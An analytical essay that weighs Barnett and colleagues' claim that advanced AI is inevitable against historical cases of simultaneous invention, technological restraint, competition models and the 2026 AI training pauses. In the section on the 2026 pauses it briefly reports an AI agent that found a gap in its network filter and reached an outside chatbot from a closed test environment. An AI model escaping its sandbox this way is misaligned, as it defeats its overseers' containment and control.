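Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor. They argue that whatever people choose now, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, because physics limits which technologies work and people have economic incentives to use the ones that do.

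Proponents of this argument point out that inventors who have never heard of each other often invent the same thing at about the same time, and that societies with no contact have developed similar technologies. They also argue that attempts to prevent a technology's development fail when it brings a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, because anyone who refuses it falls behind. Since a machine could in principle perform any task, they expect a country that rejected AI to fall far behind the rest of the world.

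Proponents of this argument narrow it to account for exceptions. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because other fuels do the same job at a similar cost, and human cloning because it would take many decades to bring any advantage. Their narrower claim is that people can delay or regulate a technology with large, immediate and irreplaceable benefits, but cannot forgo it.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that AI will replace people in virtually all jobs. That goes further than premise 5, because advanced AI could exist while laws or customers' preferences kept people in many kinds of work. But they assume that developers can build such AI. Incentives make people try to build a technology but don't guarantee that they will succeed, and commercial fusion power still doesn't exist despite the incentives to develop it. The argument might establish premise 5, and it supports the continued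 spending in premise 3, but it gives no reason to believe premise 4, that AI will improve enough to become advanced AI before its progress levels off.

### Simultaneous inventions

Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who considered independent multiple discovery "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one" in science. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium with an electric current. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

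Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. There were two discoverers in 179 cases, three in 51, four in 17, and between five and nine in the other 17. Merton also argued that many discoveries credited to one person would have had several discoverers if the others had not dropped their work on hearing the news.

A simple model shows how much these numbers can support. Suppose that an average of μ people independently make each discovery within a generation's reach. The chance that exactly k people make a given discovery is then

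P(k) = e^(−μ)·μ^k / k!

and the ratio of triple to double discoveries is μ/3. In Merton's cases that ratio is 51/179, which gives μ ≈ 0.86. The chance that nobody makes a given discovery is e^(−0.86), or about 42%. Fitting the average size of all 264 cases instead gives μ ≈ 1.4 and a 25% chance that nobody does. So multiple discoveries can be common even if each generation misses a quarter or more of what it could have found.

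The model is crude, since popular problems attract far more people than obscure ones. It also gives no evidence against later discovery. If five generations in a row search equally hard, with μ at 0.86, the chance that all of them miss is e^(−4.3), or about 1.4%. Merton's evidence therefore supports eventual discovery better than it supports discovery soon, and it supports both only while people keep looking. An unusually large number of well-funded people are trying to develop advanced AI, but they rely on similar methods and could all fail for the same reason.

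Merton's list is also biased towards success, because an invention that nobody made can't appear on it. Barnett and colleagues write that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible, but some came much later. A hot-air balloon needs only cloth, rope and fire, yet as far as we know nobody flew in one until 1783. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay, gives the example of an ancient Greek machine for tracking the sky, built in the second century BC. Nobody made another machine of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century.

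Even a perfect record of simultaneous invention would not show how likely the conditions for it were to arise. Hall and Héroult could read the same published chemistry, and both worked soon after generators had made large electric currents affordable. Their success shows that those conditions were enough, but it doesn't show that the conditions had to arise. Barnett and colleagues point out that the compute for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020 and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But much of that compute existed because video-game players had paid for the development of graphics chips and investors had then bet on neural networks.

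Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, lists other decisions that sped up the development of language models. Google published the design of the transformer instead of keeping it secret. Donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. He concludes that the world is decades closer to general intelligence as a result. That is probably an overestimate, since Google and others were already training large language models when ChatGPT came out, but these decisions surely affected the timing.

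### Isolated societies

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, monumental stone buildings and officials who collected taxes. Their civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues infer from this that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

Broad parallels between separate civilizations suggest that large farming populations tend to develop taxes and monuments, but they are much less useful for predicting a particular technology or its date. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia before 3000 BC and in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years later. If societies can converge on the same technology that far apart, convergence is compatible with advanced AI arriving in 2030 or in 4000.

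The wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the technologies that separate civilisations developed, is a weaker example. Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built paved roads, one over sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that wheelbarrows and handcarts don't need animals. Whoever is right, Mesoamericans knew of the wheel for centuries and did not put it to its most valuable use.

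The Spanish eventually brought wheeled transport to Mexico. Drago argues that defending determinism by extending the time allowed in this way makes it unfalsifiable, and Barnett and colleagues set no deadline. However, the delay fits Barnett and colleagues' view of competition. No neighbouring society used carts, so the Maya and the Aztecs had no rival with carts to fall behind.

Today's AI developers can't provide new evidence of this kind because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. Their agreement on a method is therefore weak evidence that it is the only one that works.

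### When competition compels

The case for premise 5 therefore depends mostly on competition. How much those who abstain lose depends on how large an advantage adopters gain. Suppose the countries adopting a technology start with 1% of world output, and their output grows faster than everyone else's by a continuous rate s. They will produce half of world output after ln(99)/s years. That takes 230 years with an advantage of two percentage points a year, 66 years with seven points, and 15 years with thirty. Barnett and colleagues expect advanced AI to bring very rapid growth, and their argument is much weaker without that expectation.

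But if no country has the technology, the adopters' share starts at zero and stays there, whatever the value of s. Competition explains why a technology spreads once someone has it, but to explain why someone builds it first, we have to look at what the competitors expect to gain or lose.

Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives a more careful account of how competition can produce determinism. He was responding to an old saying among historians that technology merely opens a door. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the historian Alex Roland's version, in which people choose once when they invent something and again when they decide to use it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe agreed that technology only opens the door, but added that military and economic competition "forces us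 through". If one group gains an advantage by adopting a technology, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

In Dafoe's account, every group can decline the technology, but the groups that decline tend to lose influence, so the long-run pattern looks as if nobody had a choice. He also thinks that a social system can resist a push in one direction. Germany and Japan, for example, returned to their earlier growth paths within a decade of the Second World War. Historians who study a single invention in detail, such as the bicycle, find rival designs and dead ends, and conclude that people shaped the outcome. Both views can be right, because competition may determine whether countries adopt a technology without determining its design.

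The amount of competition between states can change. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that the structure of the international system affects how hard states compete, which in turn affects how willing leaders are to speed up the adoption of technology. They study the spread of technologies that mostly came from abroad, so their work isn't direct evidence about who would build advanced AI first. But if they are right, the pressure Dafoe describes depends on politics as well as technology.

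Whether incentives make advanced AI unavoidable also depends on how dangerous the competitors think the technology is. Suppose two countries each decide whether to develop advanced AI. If it endangers both, each loses 12 points (an illustrative value) as soon as either develops it.

| A country's choice | Payoff if the other abstains | Payoff if the other develops |
|---|---|---|
| Develop, no shared danger | 10 | −2 |
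| Abstain, no shared danger | 0 | −10 |
| Develop, shared danger | −2 | −14 |
| Abstain, shared danger | 0 | −22 |

If advanced AI poses no shared danger, each country does better by developing it, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither developed it. Barnett and colleagues have this situation in mind. But when the danger is shared, a country that expects the other to abstain does better by abstaining too, so mutual restraint is stable as long as each trusts the other. Incentives can therefore favour either outcome. Better ways of negotiating and checking agreements could make restraint easier, a possibility that Barnett and colleagues don't discuss.

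They also give no way to judge a technology's advantage before seeing whether people developed it. Drago objects that they can therefore explain away any technology that people could have built but didn't by saying its advantage must not have been decisive. He is right that the claim needs an independent measure of advantage. Expected profits or military studies from the time could provide one, since they would show what people thought they were giving up.

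Drago's own counterexample is renewable energy. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute, but governments and investors supported wind and solar power until they could compete. He hopes people can similarly develop AI that assists workers before AI that replaces them. Barnett and colleagues reply to this kind of proposal with the example of cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no workers. That is a good reason to expect full automation to prevail where robots work reliably and cheaply. Drago's alternative might still slow the replacement of workers, but it is a weaker objection to premise 5, because an AI system that can assist with almost any intellectual task might already be advanced AI, or very close to it.

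### Delay and the completion conjecture

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology. But under Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, humanity will eventually obtain every physically possible capability unless development efforts cease, so any delay seems to be temporary.

But the condition about development efforts is ambiguous. People might continue research in general but refuse to develop one technology. If that counts as development ceasing, the conjecture is compatible with people refusing advanced AI for ever. Otherwise, it implies that every such refusal will eventually fail, which is a much stronger claim.

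Whether a ban on advanced AI must eventually fail depends on how the risk of failure changes over time. If a ban has a 10% chance of breaking down in each decade, its chance of surviving a century is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and its chance of surviving a thousand years is about 0.003%. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves every decade, because enforcement improves or people lose interest, the chance that the ban lasts forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. Predicting that a ban will eventually fail is therefore safe only if the temptation to break it stays strong.

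Bostrom himself thinks people can influence the order of inventions. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Drago adopts the idea and notes that people do not have to develop cyberattacks before the corresponding defences.

A delay could matter even if it only postponed the same technology. The essay *Water Above the Ocean*, which accepts a good deal of technological determinism, compares how countries left the British Empire. Its author thinks Britain was bound to lose them all, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who believes that advanced AI is inevitable can still have strong reasons to influence when and how it arrives. Barnett and colleagues want it sooner because they expect great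 benefits, including medical cures, but they devote far less of their essay to defending that judgement than to defending inevitability.

### Decisions by a few people

Critics of the Mechanize essay argue that history is too sensitive to individuals and small groups for its course to be fixed. They cite the decisions of two Soviet officers. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. Different decisions might have led to a nuclear war that set technology back by generations.

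The cases show that technology was not guaranteed to keep developing. Nuclear war remains a realistic possibility, so anyone who calls advanced AI inevitable has to assume that no such catastrophe comes first. But Petrov and Arkhipov helped prevent a disaster, which is different from choosing which technologies a functioning society develops. The effects of individual decisions can also fade, as the recovery of Germany and Japan suggests.

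An actor's influence over the course of AI therefore depends on what that actor controls. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips has far more influence than a researcher who resigns. Dafoe seems to accept something like this. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind partly because a great deal can depend on the ideas and character of key individuals at pivotal moments.

### Institutions and the pace of AI's effects

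Printers in China used movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it had much less effect in China than in Europe, partly because Chinese has thousands of characters. An invention's consequences depend on the society that uses it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes this point about AI. It considers AI transformative and expects its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argues that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than how fast its abilities improve.

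Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They also ask how institutions could test drugs faster, for instance by replacing some trials with computer simulation. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they considered both transformative and "normal".

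Kapoor and colleagues use "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence would transform society by overcoming such bottlenecks. That view concerns what happens after advanced AI arrives, whereas Barnett and colleagues mainly ask whether anyone can stop it from arriving. So a reader can accept everything Kapoor and colleagues write about institutions and still accept premise 5.

Their view does weaken the argument from competition. If hospitals, firms and governments take years to make good use of AI, early adopters will pull ahead slowly, and other countries will have more time to agree on limits. Slow adoption would also leave developers with less revenue to spend on compute, though Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue shows little sign of this yet. And a state could gain some advantages with little institutional change, such as by using AI to find weaknesses in a rival's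 computer networks.

### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

Merton also gave the classic account of how a belief can make itself true. Jedlička retells Merton's example of a bank whose customers believe it is about to fail. They withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail even if its finances had been sound.

Moore's law held partly because companies expected it to. From the early 1990s, chip companies published shared roadmaps of the improvements they would need and when. A firm that made manufacturing equipment could spend years developing a machine for a future generation of chips because it expected its customers and other suppliers to be ready at the same time. A chip company that ignored the schedule risked falling behind its rivals. Gordon Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the improvements also had to be physically possible. Companies had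 expected processors' clock speeds to keep rising too, and these levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot.

Belief in advanced AI can attract money and people in the same way. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two late-2024 essays by the heads of competing companies, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to Barkett, both men acknowledge risks but don't temper their promises, present AGI as the next stage of human progress, and imply that companies like theirs are essential to it. Altman places an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and reduces a long history of disputed research and investment decisions to the words "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that such language makes the choices of particular companies look like something nobody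 chose. Barkett also cites earlier research on how promises about a technology attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promises more likely to come true.

This reading fits Altman better than Amodei. The main passage Barkett cites for Amodei's belief in a settled direction of history is about democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei says the trend towards them holds "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett also acknowledges having no evidence of how readers reacted, so the study can show how two executives present AGI but not how much money or support their essays attracted.

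Governments may respond to the same belief. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. It says this helps sustain investment, gives governments an excuse not to act and strengthens the idea of a race with China. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

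If two countries each believe the other may develop advanced AI, that belief can start a race neither wants. Suppose the technology endangers both countries, and each thinks the other will develop it with probability q. The expected payoff is −2 − 12q for developing and −22q for abstaining, so developing is better whenever q is above 0.2. If each government puts the chance at 30%, both will develop and receive −14, although both would have received 0 if neither had. Persuading them that the other side is certain to go ahead would have the same result.

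None of this shows that the belief is false. A forecast can be correct even if a company profits from it or it comes true because people believed it. Dafoe adds that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what they can change, or they will waste effort on changes the system resists. But if advanced AI arrives only because governments and investors thought it unavoidable, and they could realistically have thought otherwise, then it was not inevitable, even though the forecast that it would arrive was correct.

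Belief does not guarantee success either. In the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at broad advances in machine intelligence. AI Now recounts that hopes of new military abilities and fear of Japanese dominance drove the programme, and that it failed even by its own standards.

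## Technologies that were held back, and attempts to slow AI

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists many cases in which people turned down a technology that offered a large advantage. Such cases should be rare if competition forces people to build any technology of this kind. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

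Some of these cases are weak evidence against premise 5, that no realistic set of human choices would prevent advanced AI. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive, and missiles could do the same job. Maas concedes that motives are hard to separate, but finds a few cases in which decision-makers acted on real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. He also thinks restraint has been more common than it appears, because people forget the dangerous weapons that nobody built.

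People can delay a technology, limit its use, or never develop it. Delaying advanced AI would change when it arrives, and limiting its use would change what people do with it, but only never developing it would contradict premise 5.

### Three cases from AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or possible harm to others. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three of them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these rough estimates of what people gave up:

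| Technology | Value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and local opposition that became national |
| Human challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards that review medical research |

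The estimates are uncertain, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Its project summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, puts the cost of avoiding nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, and the cost of avoiding challenge trials at "billions or trillions". The project looked for cases of restraint, so it can show that restraint happens but not how often.

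AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering, in the sense of cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, would cost $1–10 billion a year. A country that received only 1% of the benefit would gain $10–100 billion, so it would at worst break even if it paid for the whole programme itself. Yet no country has tried it. Scientists long treated even research on it as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Opponents still blocked outdoor experiments because nobody had shown the method to be safe, although it is hard to show this without experiments.

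Governments seem to be delaying this technology rather than giving it up. Most of the benefit lies decades away, and the method would work within months or years of starting, so they lose little by waiting. Some investors are already funding it, and in 2025 the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop it.

Some countries rejected nuclear power while others kept using it. Italians voted against it in 1987 and again in 2011, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The United States never banned it, but AI Impacts estimates that safety regulation made plants ten times as expensive to build. France continued to generate most of its electricity from nuclear power. National bans could therefore reduce the use of nuclear power and slow the fall in its cost without eliminating the technology.

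In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier. But researchers did not run one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several based on ordinary trials. AI Impacts attributes this partly to the incentives of review boards, which are blamed if a trial they approve goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well. The limit was on using an existing method, since researchers had run at least 60 challenge trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018.

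AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is whether the people who held back would have gained much by going ahead. Cleaner air benefits everyone, but the owner of a nuclear plant can't charge for it. Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month sooner. The incentive for those who could have acted may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI developers can charge for much more of the value they create, so these cases probably make restraint look easier than it would be for AI.

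### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 doctors were prescribing insulin made by modified bacteria.

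The scientists who knew the field best voluntarily stopped promising work before any harm occurred. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and they had some advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public money, and no company was yet selling a product that depended on the results.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a child after scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Nobody has verifiably cloned a person since. How long this will last is hard to judge from its duration alone, as a rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott shows. Suppose that restraint has lasted T years and that we are observing it at a random point in its total life. If u is the share of that life already past, the total is T/u, and restraint will last at least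 another t years if u is no more than T/(T + t). Since u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1,

P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t).

With T = 30, the chance that restraint lasts another 30 years is one half, and the chance that it lasts another century is 30/130, or about 23%. As t grows, the probability approaches zero for any technology, so we can't use the rule to identify which forms of restraint are permanent. For that we need reasons to think the temptation will fade or the restrictions will hold.

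In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, although most of his field opposed such experiments. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nearly all researchers followed the norm against these experiments, but one exception was enough to show that gene-edited babies were possible.

### The failures of restraint

Barnett and colleagues cite other cases where restraint failed. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave officials a way to read encrypted messages. Both policies collapsed as encryption software spread over the internet. Earlier, Britain had banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers and emigrants took the designs abroad. Samuel Slater, who left England in 1789, helped build the first successful water-powered cotton mill in the United States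 largely from memory.

However, Britain was trying to keep textile machines from others while using them widely itself, and the United States was doing the same with strong encryption. These cases are therefore better evidence about American controls on exporting AI chips to China than about an agreement not to build advanced AI.

The encryption case also has different lessons for making an AI system and for containing one. A trained model is a set of numbers that anyone can copy once it leaks, much like encryption software. But training a model takes enormous numbers of chips, which can't be sent over the internet.

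Nuclear weapons are a much better example for Barnett and colleagues. The United States built them during a war, partly for fear that Germany would do so first. Later efforts at control did not stop the Soviet Union, China or North Korea from building them, but did limit their spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. No country has used one in war since 1945.

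For premise 5, the building of the first bomb matters more than the later success in limiting the number of nuclear states, because advanced AI would exist even if only one country built it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also mainly restricts countries without the weapons, whereas preventing advanced AI would require the leading countries to restrain themselves.

### Substitutes and time

Barnett and colleagues argue that a technology can be held back if it has a good substitute or if its benefits are slow to arrive. Nuclear power fits the first condition and human cloning fits the second, but the other cases fit less neatly. Ordinary vaccine trials were a poor substitute for challenge trials if they took a month longer while COVID-19 was killing around 10,000 people a day. Geoengineering has no known substitute that could cool the planet within a year or two. Its benefits are mostly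 in the future, which may explain why nobody has used it, but a government that expected to need it would have good reason to allow research now.

Many countries gave up nuclear weapons programmes even though no conventional weapon is comparable, so a large military advantage was not enough by itself to make them continue. Japan and West Germany had American protection as a kind of substitute. South Africa had no such guarantee, yet it dismantled six finished bombs around 1990, when the threats it faced were receding and its leaders wanted to end its isolation.

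Barnett and colleagues are right that human cloning is weak evidence about technologies with immediate benefits. But cloning would have had private customers who did not need to wait for a national advantage, such as people who could not otherwise have a genetically related child. They could have supported a small industry, as pet owners do for cloned dogs. The danger to the child was a strong deterrent, because Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts and few parents or doctors would accept such odds.

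Few cases test the claim that people cannot give up technologies that have quick benefits and no good substitutes. The development of the first nuclear weapons supports the claim, while South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons and the rarity of human challenge trials count against it. These cases are too few to support a confident rule about advanced AI in either direction.

Advanced AI also has partial substitutes. A country that refused to build general systems could still use specialised ones to design drugs or predict the weather, so it would give up less than if it used no AI at all. But specialised systems would not replace most workers, and Barnett and colleagues expect the greatest gains to come from replacing them.

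### How few developers there are

In *On Inevitability*, the software developer Fernando Borretti (2026) argues that AI is far easier to control than most technologies people call inevitable. He says "it will happen eventually" is no reason to do something now, because almost anything might happen over a million years. Instead, he suggests asking whether something is "*n*-inevitable", meaning bound to happen within *n* years. He denies that AGI is inevitable within five years or superintelligence within ten, because only two companies, both in the same city, really lead the field. They share methods, exchange staff and spend hundreds of billions of dollars to make progress. He adds that only the United States and China are in the race for AI, whereas North Korea could build a nuclear weapon.

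Probably more than two companies can build powerful AI. Google, Meta and xAI all train very large models, as do several Chinese companies, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". But they all depend on a very narrow supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips.

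Holding back a technology is harder with more developers, because every one of them has to abstain. If each has a 95% chance of abstaining for a decade, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 90% with two developers, 77% with five and 8% with fifty. The choices would not be independent in practice, since one developer's defection would tempt the others and a good agreement would restrain them all. Still, an agreement among five developers is much easier to reach and check than one among fifty.

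This advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper. Suppose the first advanced AI system would cost $10 billion to train, that chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, and that algorithms also improve. The time until the same system costs $10 million, which thousands of organisations could afford, depends on how fast they improve:

| Yearly gain in algorithm efficiency | Yearly fall in training cost | Years from $10 billion to $10 million |
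|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (recent pace) | 3.9-fold | 5 |
| 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold | 9 |
| None | 1.3-fold | 26 |

A ban that covered only the largest training runs would therefore fail within years unless it also slowed research on algorithms. It might slow that research somewhat, since many of the biggest efficiency gains have come from methods that work best at large scale. Borretti's argument, though strong for the next few years, is weak over the next fifty.

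### Visibility, reward and danger

Large data centres are hard to hide because of the land and power they need, but it is harder to tell what they are being used for. AI Impacts notes that anyone can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, while a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the chips or to the company's records, which could expose valuable commercial secrets. The missile site inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in the late 1980s did not expose their most valuable commercial secrets.

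The rewards of AI are also larger and more immediate than those in most past cases of restraint. Writing in Verfassungsblog, Maas lists features that helped people give up earlier technologies: a long period of development without profit, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He considers all of these weak or absent for AI. Developers can sell each model while they work on the next, so they don't have to spend for a decade before earning revenue.

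Borretti answers the economic argument in two ways. First, people have given up other valuable technologies through regulation, including nuclear power in many places. Second, if superintelligence ended human control, people would not receive its economic benefits. The second answer works only if those in charge believe it. In the earlier example of two countries facing a shared danger, each could do better by abstaining if it expected the other to abstain. But if one country thinks it can control the technology, it is back in a race.

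The leaders of AI companies disagree with Borretti about the danger. Amodei considers the risks serious, but thinks good choices can make them very small. He calls stopping or pausing development "infeasible and undesirable", because AI could bring great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

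OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, comes closer to abstention. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want to keep building smarter AI but "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such a limit could rule out systems far more capable than people while still allowing advanced AI, which only has to match people. So premise 5 could still be true even if every company adopted the limit.

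### The pauses of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case this became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Their central request was for an international effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, but it came from people whose careers and shares depend on AI, and according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

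Then, in August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in parts of its development. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) describes this as the company's first pause in response to safety concerns. OpenAI had found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own rules required a pause. It was also rewriting those rules, most of which dated from 2023. Anthropic did not pause. According to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026), it believed its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary.

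A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in a closed test environment found a gap in its network filter and reached a public chatbot outside, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models but kept ChatGPT and its paid services for developers running. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives 1 October as the end of the training pause.

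Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said no security incident prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it for research on making future models more capable.

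These decisions are good evidence that competition does not control every choice a company makes. Two leading companies accepted delays despite having close rivals, and OpenAI did so without knowing whether anyone else would stop. The decisions also show that a company can quickly halt its most advanced training when it wants to.

But the pauses were too short to test whether companies would accept a large loss. A company can accept a short pause because it expects to resume before its rivals get far ahead. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, stopping all progress for eleven days would leave it about 7% shorter than it would otherwise have been. Six weeks would leave it 23% shorter, and a year about 90% shorter. The actual pauses probably had less effect than these figures suggest, because researchers could continue with other work. OpenAI also kept its customers and revenue throughout.

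Both companies paused so that they could build more capable models more safely, and neither was considering whether to give up. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, so the pauses do not contradict their position. But the pauses also do not support the claim that every pause must end. The recombinant DNA pause ended partly because scientists found ways to make the experiments safer, then learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared. If AI researchers instead found that the danger was greater than they had feared and that they could not reduce it, they would not have the same reason to resume.

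### Government controls and the objections to them

A government can take a leading AI model off the market, at least briefly, even against the interests of a powerful company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, nearly three weeks later. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October that the administration had in effect created a licensing system, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any such requirement. The withdrawal limited the use of existing models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

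Borretti says AI companies have little political power to resist regulation. The June episode partly supports this claim. But Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, says the industry backed President Trump's programme of deregulation, then complained that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Companies that can help put a government in office have some influence over its rules, even if they cannot always predict what it will do.

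Amodei wants Congress to replace such improvisation with law. His proposals would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and allow the government to slow the most advanced development. Under the proposed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. If a company trained such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each one out of this research for half the time before the next arrived. The company could still use its older models, so research would slow by less than half.

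*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, reviews three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest, since it would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to more than 800.

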